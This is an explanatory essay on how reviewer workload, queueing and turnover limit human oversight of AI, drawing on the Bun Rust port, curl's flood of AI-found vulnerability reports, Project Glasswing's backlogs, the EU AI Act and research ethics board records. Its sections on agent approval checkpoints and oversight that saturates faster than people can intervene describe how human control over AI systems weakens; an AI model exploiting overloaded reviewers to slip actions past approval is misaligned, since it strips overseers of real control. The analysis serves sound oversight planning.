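# Reviewer workload and turnover as a limit on AI oversight

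## What AI reviewers do and what limits them

Human oversight of AI means that people examine AI systems, or what those systems produce and do, with the power to change, delay or stop them. Companies and governments rely on it heavily, but the people who do it can read only so much in a day. The software engineer Jarred Sumner reached that limit on a single project in May 2026. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude did the work in eleven days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

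Reading all of that at one line per second, without sleep, would have taken 280 hours, longer than the whole project lasted, so Sumner divided up the checking. At least two further copies of Claude looked for faults in each change, seeing the change but not the reasoning behind it. Sumner read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and ran Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. The change was merged once every test passed on every platform and Sumner had confirmed that the tests were really running. In an outside account, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely argues that repeating the feat takes an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

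A human formally reviewed the million lines, in that someone with the authority to refuse the change looked at it and accepted it. But most of the assurance came from the tests and the AI reviewers, and a project with weaker tests could have followed the same process and learned much less. Anyone who runs an oversight function faces the same general problem of working out how many cases a given group of people can handle before their approval stops providing much assurance, and when the number of people is not the problem.

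### Terms

In a *review*, a person or body examines a case and can approve, change, delay or stop it. A *case* is one unit of review work, such as a study protocol, a post, a code change, a model release or an AI agent's proposed action. The number of cases depends on the unit chosen. The Bun port, for example, was one case if the unit is the final merge, but 6,502 cases if the unit is the commit (a saved step in the work). A count of closed cases is therefore of little use unless the office also reports how big they were.

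*Deployment velocity* is the number of releases, changes or agent actions an organisation puts into use in a given time. *Throughput* is the number of cases a review body finishes in that time, and the *backlog* is the cases still awaiting a decision. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, have seen the gap between incoming work and throughput widen. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, reported in May that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also longer and better than before, but this helps only in part because better reports take more time to assess. In an October talk, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said that assessing one report takes hours to days. If each report takes one person a full day and more than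 one arrives daily, that person's backlog grows every day.

*Scrutiny* is how closely a reviewer examines a case, as distinct from whether a formal review took place. *Turnover*, or attrition, is the share of reviewers who leave in a year.

The *binding limit* is the only constraint that raises output when relaxed, and it can change over time. For years, the skill to find flaws was scarce in software security. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who formerly led security for the programming language Go, argues that language models have ended that scarcity and that the bottleneck is now working out which reported flaws are real. Stenberg's talk included an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer spending thirty minutes on each finding would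 need 1,780 hours to sort them, which is most of a working year and would cost about $128,000, before fixing anything. A cheaper scan would barely reduce that company's total cost. Faster repairs would not help curl much either, since Stenberg says that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw.

### When the human acts

Forms of oversight differ most in when a person steps in, because the timing determines what harm a delay causes and who bears it.

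With *approval before release*, nothing goes into use until a reviewer agrees. A waiting case can do no new harm, but whatever it was meant to repair stays broken. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or security problems. That delay would have come from writing code, but a year-long review would have kept users waiting for the same fixes. The developer feels the effects of such a delay directly and can usually quantify them, so reviewers who approve releases should expect steady pressure to hurry.

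*Approval of single actions* happens while a system runs. An AI agent is usually a language model in a loop that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for an Australian government department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the loop pauses until a person agrees. A delay at a checkpoint stalls the agent and everything that depends on it. If twenty agents each ask for permission once every ten minutes, their one supervisor receives a request every thirty seconds and has no time left to find out what any of the agents is trying to do. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them.

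In a looser form of this, a person watches the system and intervenes only when something looks wrong. Sumner did this for most of the eleven days. About two minutes into the first full run, copies of Claude began issuing commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Watching doesn't delay the work, but if the person responds slowly, the system can do more damage before they intervene.

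*Checks afterwards* cover systems and changes already in use, through audits, user complaints, incident reports or samples of past decisions. After the Bun merge, the team did eleven rounds of AI security review and set up continuous automated testing of the parts that read files. The team counts 19 known regressions from the port (things that used to work and stopped working) and has fixed them all. While a case waits at this stage, the fault keeps affecting people, though no release is held up. Those people seldom know that a queue exists, so they can't press for speed as a developer with a blocked release can. Stenberg says the curl team could ignore the reports but doesn't, out of conscience and pride.

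Most organisations use some mixture of the three, and a sensible mixture depends partly on which actions they can undo. A team can reverse a bad code change the next morning, but checking after a file has leaked mainly helps them learn what happened, since they can't recall the file.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse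 that output, and halt the system safely. They are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

A companion provision covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and report serious incidents. They are largely free to decide how to organise their own resources for this.

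Neither article caps the number of cases per overseer or sets a minimum time for each. Article 14(5) comes closest to a staffing rule. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it. This roughly doubles the human work per identification, but the requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A regulator could still argue that a trained person given a thousand decisions a day does not oversee them "effectively" or lacks the "necessary support". The duty to match oversight to risk would strengthen that argument, but the regulator would have to make it separately for each deployer.

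None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the amended Article 113 of the Act contains both dates. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The regulation also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

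### Four older kinds of review body

The law gives no figure for how much work one overseer can handle, and AI oversight offices are new, so much of the useful evidence has to come from bodies that have done similar work for longer.

Research ethics boards decide whether a study on human subjects may go ahead. In the United States these are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and federal rules require each to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved. This is the closest parallel to approval before a model release, but IRB members review a finite protocol that sets out what the researchers intend to do, whereas nobody can determine a model's future behaviour from its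 documentation, and the developer may update the model the following week.

A hospital ethics committee typically includes doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains, and often a lawyer or a member of the public. Clinicians and families bring it hard decisions, such as whether to withdraw life support. The committee usually only advises, so it only just fits the definition of review given above. It is included here because it hears a case only when somebody recognises that a decision is difficult and asks for help. AI oversight depends on the same step, called *escalation*, wherever an automatic system or junior reviewer must pass a case up to a human with authority. However, a committee can sit down with the people involved, while an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour leaves no time for that.

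Content moderation teams are the best match on volume. Moderators, many of them contractors at outsourcing firms, decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. A removal takes effect at once and stands unless someone reverses it on appeal. Software usually sorts the material before a person sees it, much as AI monitors now sort agent actions. But a moderator can often judge a post on its own, while an agent's latest action may look harmless to anyone who has not seen the earlier ones. Moderators also spend their days looking at violent and abusive material, which code reviewers do not, so turnover among moderators may be a poor guide to turnover among code reviewers.

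Corporate AI boards deal with AI directly, so no analogy is needed. But the name covers bodies as different as a council of outside experts who give advice, a group of executives who vet products, and a committee of directors who can hold back a release. Whether a board's decision is binding depends on rules that the company wrote and can often change. These boards also tend to consider a few large questions rather than many small ones, and companies publish little about their workload, so they are better evidence about reviewers' authority than about how much work reviewers can handle.

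### How capacity fails

The most visible failure is a growing queue, which is at least easy to measure. *Utilisation* is the ratio of the hours of work arriving to the hours reviewers have. Waiting times become painfully long some way before this ratio reaches 1, and once it does, the backlog can't be expected to clear.

Reviewers can also keep the queue short by checking work less closely, which improves the throughput figures. Tate and Yang describe this in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, which covers offices that use generative AI. A colleague with a chatbot produces a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the expert who must sign it off needs hours to read and correct it, and sometimes has to "let it go". Their account draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

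A review body can also lose people or power. Tate and Yang heard of overloaded experts burning out and resigning, and they warn that more junior colleagues, who are readier to trust AI output and quicker to approve it, may take over. The headcount can then stay the same and the queue can even move faster. A company can also take away a board's power by dissolving it, no longer sending it cases or releasing the product over its objection, however many reviewers the board has and however carefully they read. Adding staff will shorten a queue and usually restore some scrutiny, but it won't help a board whose refusals the company can ignore.

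## Calculating when reviewers can no longer keep up

An office can calculate its utilisation from three figures: the number of cases that arrive each week, the hours each case takes, and the hours its reviewers really have for review. All three are easy to get wrong, and the common mistakes make an office look less busy than it is.

### Measuring the load

The first figure should be the number of cases that arrive. Closures are a poor measure of demand, because an overloaded office closes about the same number of cases every week however many come in, even as its backlog grows. The count should cover at least a couple of months, to include both quiet and busy weeks, and use the same unit throughout.

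Hours per case means staff time, added up over everyone who works on the case. If two reviewers spend two hours each, the case takes four hours, even if three weeks pass between its arrival and the decision. Rework belongs in the figure too, whether it is a second look after the developer revises an application or an afternoon spent on an incident that the first review should have prevented. (An office can instead log a returning case as a new arrival, but doing both counts the work twice.)

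Rework is easy to miss because it often appears weeks later. In *Queue & AI*, a mathematical paper on how AI assistance affects queues, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) advise organisations to track cases after hand-off and record which ones return. They also warn about rework that falls to customers, auditors or another team. This rework never enters the office's log, so the office appears to have gained capacity when it has only moved the work elsewhere.

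Review hours are the hours left in the working week after meetings, training, leave, reporting and unfilled posts. Suppose an AI review office, called the *example office* from here on, employs ten reviewers on 40-hour weeks. Their calendars show 25 hours each for review, or 250 in total. Fifty cases arrive each week and take an average of 4 hours each, including rework. Reviewers therefore need 200 of their 250 review hours, a utilisation of 0.80. If the manager had divided by the 400 contract hours instead, the result would have been 0.50, and the manager might have agreed to take on nearly twice as many cases.

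An average over the whole office can also hide a shortage of one kind of reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as the time of whichever group is scarcest, often the senior people who handle the hard cases. Suppose two senior reviewers share the job of signing off every case, and this takes one of the four hours each case needs. Together they have 50 hours a week, and 50 hours of sign-off work arrive each week. Their utilisation is 1 while the office's is 0.80, so cases will pile up waiting for a signature.

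### From utilisation to waiting time

To turn utilisation into a wait, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

W = (u / (1 − u)) × ((1 + c²) / 2) × (m / C)

W is the average wait before anyone starts on a case, u is utilisation, m is the mean hours per case, and C is the review hours available per week. The variance of hours per case divided by the square of the mean is c², which measures how much cases vary in length. If every case took equally long, c² would be 0. In the example office it is 1, which would happen if four cases in five took 2 hours and the fifth took 12.

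The formula comes from adding up the work ahead of a new case. With probability u, the office is already working on a case, and the new one must wait for it to finish. Long cases take up more of the week than short ones, so new cases arrive during them disproportionately often. The remaining work averages (1 + c²)/2 times the mean time per case, which is m/C weeks. The new case must also wait for those already in line. The number in line is the arrival rate times W, and clearing them takes u × W. So W equals u × ((1 + c²)/2) × (m/C), plus u × W, and solving for W puts 1 − u in the denominator. As utilisation approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises steeply.

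At 50 cases a week, the example office has u/(1 − u) = 4, (1 + c²)/2 = 1 and m/C = 4/250. Their product is 0.064 weeks, or about 2.6 working hours.

| Cases arriving per week | Hours of work per week | Utilisation | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.80 | 2.6 working hours |
| 55 | 220 | 0.88 | 4.7 working hours |
| 60 | 240 | 0.96 | 15 working hours |
| 62 | 248 | 0.99 | 79 working hours |
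| 100 | 400 | 1.60 | none; the backlog grows by 37.5 cases a week |

Going from 50 to 60 cases a week adds a fifth to the work and makes the wait six times as long. Two more cases a week multiply the wait by about five, to roughly two weeks. A manager who starts hiring only after complaints arrive will therefore usually be too late, because the office seems to be coping until shortly before it falls behind, and new reviewers need time to learn the job.

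In the last row, the load has doubled, as the rate of security reports to curl did between 2025 and 2026. The office can finish 250/4 = 62.5 cases a week, but 100 arrive. After 13 weeks it has nearly 490 undecided cases, which would take almost eight weeks to clear even if no more came in.

These waits are approximations because the formula treats the ten reviewers as one very fast reviewer. A real team works on up to ten cases at once, so someone is more likely to be free when a new case arrives. A standard formula for ten separate reviewers gives a wait of 1.3 hours instead of 2.6 at 50 cases a week, and about 14 hours instead of 15 at 60, so pooling makes little difference at loads high enough to be a concern. These waits don't include the review itself. A reviewer with 25 review hours in a 40-hour week needs 6.4 working hours to finish a 4-hour case.

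The formula also leaves out meeting dates. If the office can decide cases only at a fortnightly meeting, a case that arrives at a random moment waits a week on average for the next one, so the 2.6-hour wait hardly matters. The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently, though releases tend to bunch before a conference or the end of a quarter. Bartolucci and Vivo correct for bunching by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with the squared variation of the gaps between arrivals. If that squared variation were 3, the example office's wait at 50 cases would double to about 5 hours.

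The calculation can distinguish a two-hour wait from a two-week one and show how close an office is to the point where a small increase in workload makes waits much longer. It isn't precise enough to justify promising applicants a date.

### Why faster drafts can lengthen the queue

Many offices will try to catch up by having AI draft the reviews and asking people only to check them. Bartolucci and Vivo wrote their paper mainly to show that this can shorten the average case and still lengthen the queue. Most drafts need only a quick check, but some contain an error that the reviewer misses, and those come back later as long cases. The wait depends on both the mean time per case, which falls, and c², which rises.

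In their illustration, a person working alone takes an hour per case, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI drafts, the reviewer spends half an hour checking each one. In 15% of cases, an error gets through and later adds an average of two hours and twenty minutes of work. The mean time per case falls 15%, to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25.

Whether the drafts lengthen the queue depends on how busy the team already was. If its utilisation without AI is 0.5, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without the drafts and 42 minutes with them. If it is 0.9, the drafts cut the wait from about 5 hours to about 3. The waits are equal at a utilisation of around 0.76. Below that point the team has slack, so the time saved shortens the wait by less than the occasional long case lengthens it. Above it, the wait rises steeply with utilisation, so the time saved matters more.

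The example office could tolerate more variation than the team in that illustration, because its cases are already uneven. At a utilisation of 0.80, a 15% saving in mean hours would shorten its queue as long as c² stayed below about 3.4. But c² is hard to estimate because it depends on rare failures that take many hours to handle, and an office that measures for only a month may not see any.

For a team that is already overloaded, the calculation is simpler because whether the backlog can stop growing depends only on the mean time per case. With 100 cases a week, the example office needs to cut its average from 4 hours to under 2.5. If an AI-assisted case takes 2 hours of human time in total, more than three quarters of cases must use the AI. If it takes 2.5 hours or more, even using the AI for every case won't be enough. The calculation counts the time people spend checking drafts and fixing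 the errors they missed, not the time the AI takes to write.

Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that the effect can happen, and under what conditions, but their numbers are illustrative and don't measure how often it does. They also hold the AI's error rate fixed, though a better model would produce fewer of the long cases. They point out that the argument applies outside AI too. Outsourcing work or handing it to junior staff can also make the typical case quicker and the bad ones worse.

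Their model also assumes that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above some cut-off. Time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so a sensible reviewer raises the cut-off as the queue lengthens. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the cut-off rises from roughly 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let through drafts they would have checked when the queue was shorter, even though more of the drafts now contain errors.

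Reviewers under pressure spend less time on each case, which lowers m, so the office calculates a lower utilisation and wrongly concludes that it is coping. The hours per case should come from weeks in which reviewers had enough time, or from a sample of cases that they examine at a pace they would be willing to defend.

### When an answer comes too late

A wait of a few hours is a nuisance for a model release, but it may defeat the purpose of asking a human to approve an AI agent's action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for software that enforces rules on AI agents, sets a time limit for every type of action that requires human approval. The limit is how long someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the expected wait for a human is longer than that, Besanson counts the escalation as a failure, even if utilisation is below 1 and the queue is stable. When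 no human can answer in time, the software must refuse the action.

Besanson's worked example is an agent that places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager, and the software refuses it after ten minutes without an answer. Suppose one manager handles these requests, twelve arrive every hour, and each takes four minutes on average with c² = 1. Utilisation is 0.80, the same as in the example office. But the average wait is 16 minutes, so many orders would lapse before the manager had opened them. A second manager would cut the average wait to under a minute. An office that approves agents' actions may therefore need to staff for a much lower utilisation than one that approves releases.

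Refusing unanswered requests by default loses the company some sound orders, but Besanson argues that letting them through would be worse, because the approval rule would stop applying whenever the manager was busy. Besanson also proposes escalating earlier, which gives people longer to respond but sends them more requests, so it can lengthen the queue it was meant to shorten. Approval of an irreversible action, such as sending out a confidential file, is useful only if the software holds the action until someone approves it.

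Besanson presents this as a reading of what effective oversight means under Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets no waiting time. The paper's experiments simulate a purchasing task to test whether the software enforces its rules, not whether real managers answer in time. That part of the argument rests on the queueing formula alone.

Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that choosing more carefully which cases go to people relieves overloaded reviewers only up to a point. In their model, every case arrives with a risk score. The system handles cases below a cut-off automatically and sends the rest to human experts, and it can move the cut-off at any time. The best policy raises the cut-off as the queue grows, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers do. But the organisation's safety standard sets a maximum cut-off, and cases that score above it must go to a person however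 long the queue is.

Those cases form a compulsory workload, which grows when the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because the world has changed since it was trained. Wang and Rachev average this workload over good and bad periods and compare the result with what the experts can handle. If the average is smaller, some policy meets the safety standard and keeps the queue finite. If it is larger, then under any policy either the backlog grows without end or the system starts automatically handling cases that the standard reserves for people.

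The example office can finish 62.5 cases a week. Suppose it supervises a system that makes 1,000 decisions a week, of which 5% exceed the maximum cut-off in a normal week and 8% in a bad week, when the system is performing badly. The compulsory workload is then 50 cases in a normal week and 80 in a bad one. If a quarter of weeks are bad, the average is 57.5, so the office falls behind by 17.5 cases in each bad week but eventually catches up. If half of weeks are bad, the average is 65, and the backlog keeps growing whatever cut-off the office chooses.

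At that point, Wang and Rachev write, the organisation can only hire more people or limit what comes in. It could also relax the standard, but someone should decide that openly rather than let the standard slip because reviewers are busy. The proof is simple and hard to dispute if its assumptions are granted, but it optimistically assumes that the system knows each case's risk score immediately and that the human experts are just as reliable at the end of a bad week as at the start. Real offices would probably run into trouble sooner. The paper also includes a simulation of content moderation, but no field data.

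### Testing whether reviewers are the limit

These calculations cover only reviewers' time, and cases can be slow for other reasons. Reviewers are the limit if adding one would raise the number of cases the office finishes. At 50 cases a week, an eleventh reviewer in the example office would cut the average wait from 2.6 hours to 1.6, but the office would still finish 50 cases because only 50 arrive. At 100 cases a week, the same reviewer would raise output from 62.5 cases to 68.75, so reviewers are the limit, and the office needs at least 17 of them to keep up.

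A manager can mostly tell from the office's own records whether a shortage of reviewers is limiting output, which is useful because few managers can hire someone just to find out. For a sample of recent cases, the manager can add up the days each one spent waiting for a reviewer, an applicant's reply, a developer's fix, or an executive's decision. The manager can also check whether output fell when a reviewer was away for a few weeks. If it didn't, reviewers were probably not what was limiting it.

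A quicker check uses Little's law, which states that the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate times the average time each stays open. The example office receives 50 cases a week, and each spends about 9 working hours, or 0.22 weeks, waiting for a reviewer and being reviewed, so about 11 cases should be open at once. If the office's register lists 150, nearly 140 of them are waiting for something other than a reviewer. An extra reviewer would do almost nothing to reduce that number, but a deadline for applicants' replies might reduce it.

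Whether reviewers can keep up can also change from one stage of a process to the next, as it has in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Since April 2026 the company has given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and has itself used that and other models to scan open-source software. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and to its knowledge they had patched 629.

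The company also keeps a ledger of individual flaws, which lists fewer repairs than the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

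The first queue forms at the security firms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that they had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August, which means they reviewed about 140 a week from then until November. The total found rose by 11,813 between the two snapshots compared in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The earlier snapshot appears to date from the same August update, since its counts of fixed and withdrawn flaws match, which would mean around 1,200 new candidates arrived each week. If every candidate needed outside review, work would be arriving more than eight times as fast as the firms complete it, and they would need about four years to clear the candidates that had already accumulated.

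That ratio is somewhat too high because of how Anthropic counts cases. The ledger has 7,349 entries, and 1,654 of them are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates mostly show that the count of arrivals was inflated. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Removing a similar share of the candidates would still leave several times more work than the firms complete. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

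More reviewers at the security firms would clearly help confirm flaws, but they would do much less to make software safer, because thousands of reported flaws are already waiting with the maintainers. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted an earlier dashboard reading of 97 flaws patched out of 1,596 disclosed. Since that reading, maintainers have patched about 23 flaws a week while receiving reports of about 150 more. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update also from May, mentions that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

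According to the same update, business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, several times more than the open-source maintainers had patched. Anthropic attributes this largely to the businesses repairing their own code without going through volunteers. Finding flaws was easy in both settings, and the difference arose in getting them fixed.

The count of repairs is incomplete. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Patches also lag behind reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some that maintainers release without an announcement. These gaps make the project look less productive than it is, but they don't explain why the backlog of open-source reports keeps growing.

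Review takes up part of the maintainers' time. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws directly, without the outside check. It now also offers *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends participating projects reports that no human has looked at. The company recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Poireault writes that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic for curl. According to VulnCheck, the team had published 34 of them by early November. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine still to assess.

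Reports that skip the outside check shorten Anthropic's queue but lengthen the maintainers'. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that a single office's figures will miss this kind of displacement. More reviewers at the security firms could spare maintainers some of the false reports, but they wouldn't give anyone more hours to write and release patches. An extra person working for the maintainers could both screen out false reports and help with patches.

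## Setting realistic review times from the record of research ethics boards

AI companies publish little about how long their reviews take, but American universities and hospitals have been measuring their ethics boards' work since at least the 1990s. A new AI office can use those records to estimate roughly how many hours a case needs and how many weeks an applicant should expect to wait. It can also see which parts of the work are easiest to overlook in a forecast.

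### The path of a study

A researcher sends the board a protocol, which describes the planned study, and the consent form that participants will sign. Staff usually check both for gaps before a member sees them, a step called pre-review. The next step depends mainly on risk, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some low-risk research, such as an anonymous survey, is *exempt* from board review, although someone other than the researcher should confirm that it qualifies. A study whose risks don't exceed those of daily life or a routine medical examination can often get *expedited* review, which requires only one experienced member but isn't necessarily quick. Anything riskier goes to the *full board*, where a majority of members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to discuss it.

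Boards often ask for changes before they approve a study. In *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) surveyed more than 2,000 researchers, board members and staff for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The survey covered one year's work, mostly from 1995, at 491 boards, a third of which had approved no protocol as first submitted. A new federal board described in *A Rare Opportunity* (2019) averaged 2.76 reviews and 93 days per protocol over its first three years. An office that plans for one reading of each case will underestimate its workload, even if the second and third readings are quicker.

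Boards also don't always choose lighter review when the rules allow it, and permission to sort cases saves no time if reviewers don't use it. Bell and colleagues found that between 25% and 77% of boards routinely gave low-risk studies closer review than the rules required, depending on the type of research and how busy the boards were.

### Work that continues after approval

Ethics boards continue to review a study after approving it. Researchers need permission to amend the study and must report unexpected harms, and riskier studies need a new review, called continuing review, at least once a year. In the year that Bell and colleagues measured, the boards did about 284,000 reviews, of which 37% were first reviews, 41% were continuing reviews, and 22% were reviews of amendments.

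Later reviews take much less time than first reviews. Counting everyone's time except the researcher's, the busiest tenth of boards spent an average of 7.1 hours on a first review, 1.3 hours on a continuing review and 1 hour on an amendment. The quietest tenth spent more than twice as long, at 14.9, 2.8 and 2.5 hours. With the national mix of cases, later reviews would take between a fifth and a quarter of a board's time on either set of figures. A workload forecast based only on new applications would need to be raised by about 30%.

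That is enough to overload the example office. Its 50 cases a week take 200 of the 250 hours available. If all 50 were new and later reviews added 30% to those hours, demand would rise to 260 hours, utilisation would rise from 0.80 to 1.04, and the backlog would grow.

AI systems are likely to change more often than clinical studies do. The boards that Bell and colleagues studied handled about 0.6 amendments a year for every new study, whereas a developer that updates a model every month would submit twelve. Even at the busiest boards' rate of one hour per amendment, reviewing a year of updates would take longer than the first review.

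Amendments and renewals also build up slowly, so a new office can easily overlook them. *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* describes a university whose seven boards receive about 2,200 new studies a year and have about 6,300 approved or exempt studies on their books. If those numbers are steady, then by Little's law a study stays on the books for an average of nearly three years. An office with a similar pattern would see amendments and renewals increase for about three years after it opened, even if new applications never rose. If it hired only enough staff for its first year's workload, it would have too few by the third year.

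Some of this work protects nobody because the study never enrolls a participant. According to *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)*, 144 studies at Northwestern University closed without enrolling anyone. After the initial submissions, researchers sent the board 607 more for these studies, including renewals, revisions and safety reports, or more than four per study. An office could avoid some of this work by periodically asking project owners whether their projects are still going ahead.

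### Less time per case at busy boards

In the survey by Bell and colleagues, members of the busiest boards each spent an average of 108 hours a year on board work, compared with 28 for members of the quietest.

Despite those longer hours, each new study got much less of the members' time. Members at the quietest boards together spent about 7 hours on a first review (47% of the 14.9-hour total), compared with less than 2 hours at the busiest (26% of 7.1 hours). Administrative staff made up part of the difference, spending about 1 hour per study at the quietest boards and 3.5 at the busiest. These are estimates, because Bell and colleagues had to infer how members and staff divided their time among different kinds of review.

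Bell and colleagues thought high-volume boards most likely spent less time per review because staff checks saved members work and because these boards used exemptions and expedited review more. Greater use of exemptions and expedited review can explain only part of the gap. Among boards that used them less than average, the high-volume ones still spent 8.1 hours on a first review and the low-volume ones 16.1. Experience and good staff work may account for the rest, but so may hasty reading, and counting hours can't distinguish between these causes.

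The busiest boards also had shorter discussions, averaging 3 minutes for a new full-board study, compared with 21 at the quietest. Members do much of their reading beforehand, so a study discussed for 3 minutes may still have been examined. But 3 minutes leaves little time for a non-scientist to question an expert, which is a large part of why mixed boards meet.

### How regulators judged the load

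Two federal reports in June 1998 disagreed about how well the boards were working. Bell and colleagues concluded that the system was working well and needed no major adjustment. Only 4% of the board members they surveyed thought a heavy workload might be compromising the quality of review. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, warned that boards reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

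The inspectors had visited boards at six large academic medical centres. First reviews at these sites had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while many boards' staffing and budgets had stayed the same. A recent meeting typically lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 first reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm, or about 100 seconds per item. Continuing review was affected most. One board approved several renewals and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. A member of another board told the inspectors that he looked through the renewal summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had.

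The members' confidence is weak evidence that their boards worked well, because they were rating themselves. When the inspectors asked officials why they thought their boards were effective, almost all pointed to the absence of serious problems or complaints. The inspectors' evidence is also limited, since they gathered information from about 75 boards but audited none. They said they had not documented widespread harm to participants. In a companion report on low-volume boards, the HHS Office of Inspector General found no significant rise in cases and was more worried about limited resources.

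Together, the two reports make a good case that busy boards gave each study much less time, but they don't establish whether participants were worse off. An AI office therefore shouldn't treat the busiest boards' hours as a safe minimum. The absolute figures may not transfer to AI, but the twofold gap between boards doing the same job is a reason to be wary of copying another office's average, which may already reflect hurried reviews.

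Nearly two years after the warning, CancerNetwork reported, the inspectors followed up and found few of their recommended reforms in place. By 2023 there was still no agreed way to tell whether a board was doing its job well. GAO counted about 2,300 active US boards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, had averaged 133 board inspections a year, roughly one for every seventeen boards. The HHS office that oversees federally funded research aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. These inspections check whether boards follow the rules, and neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people. GAO acknowledged that this is hard to assess, since there are no validated measures and boards are only one of several safeguards. The HHS office then asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, how to measure effectiveness, and the committee approved its recommendations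 in October 2023 (SACHRP, 2023).

The regulations require boards to have sufficient staff but give no number, which makes the rule as vague as the AI Act's requirement of "necessary support". Marjorie Speers, who ran the main accrediting body, defended the wording in IRB Advisor's *IRBs say there's too much work, not enough help* (2005), saying there is no single way to staff a board. Speers instead offered a rule of thumb that taking a couple of weeks to get a protocol onto a meeting agenda is probably fine, but a few months is unreasonable.

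### What staff surveys can and can't establish

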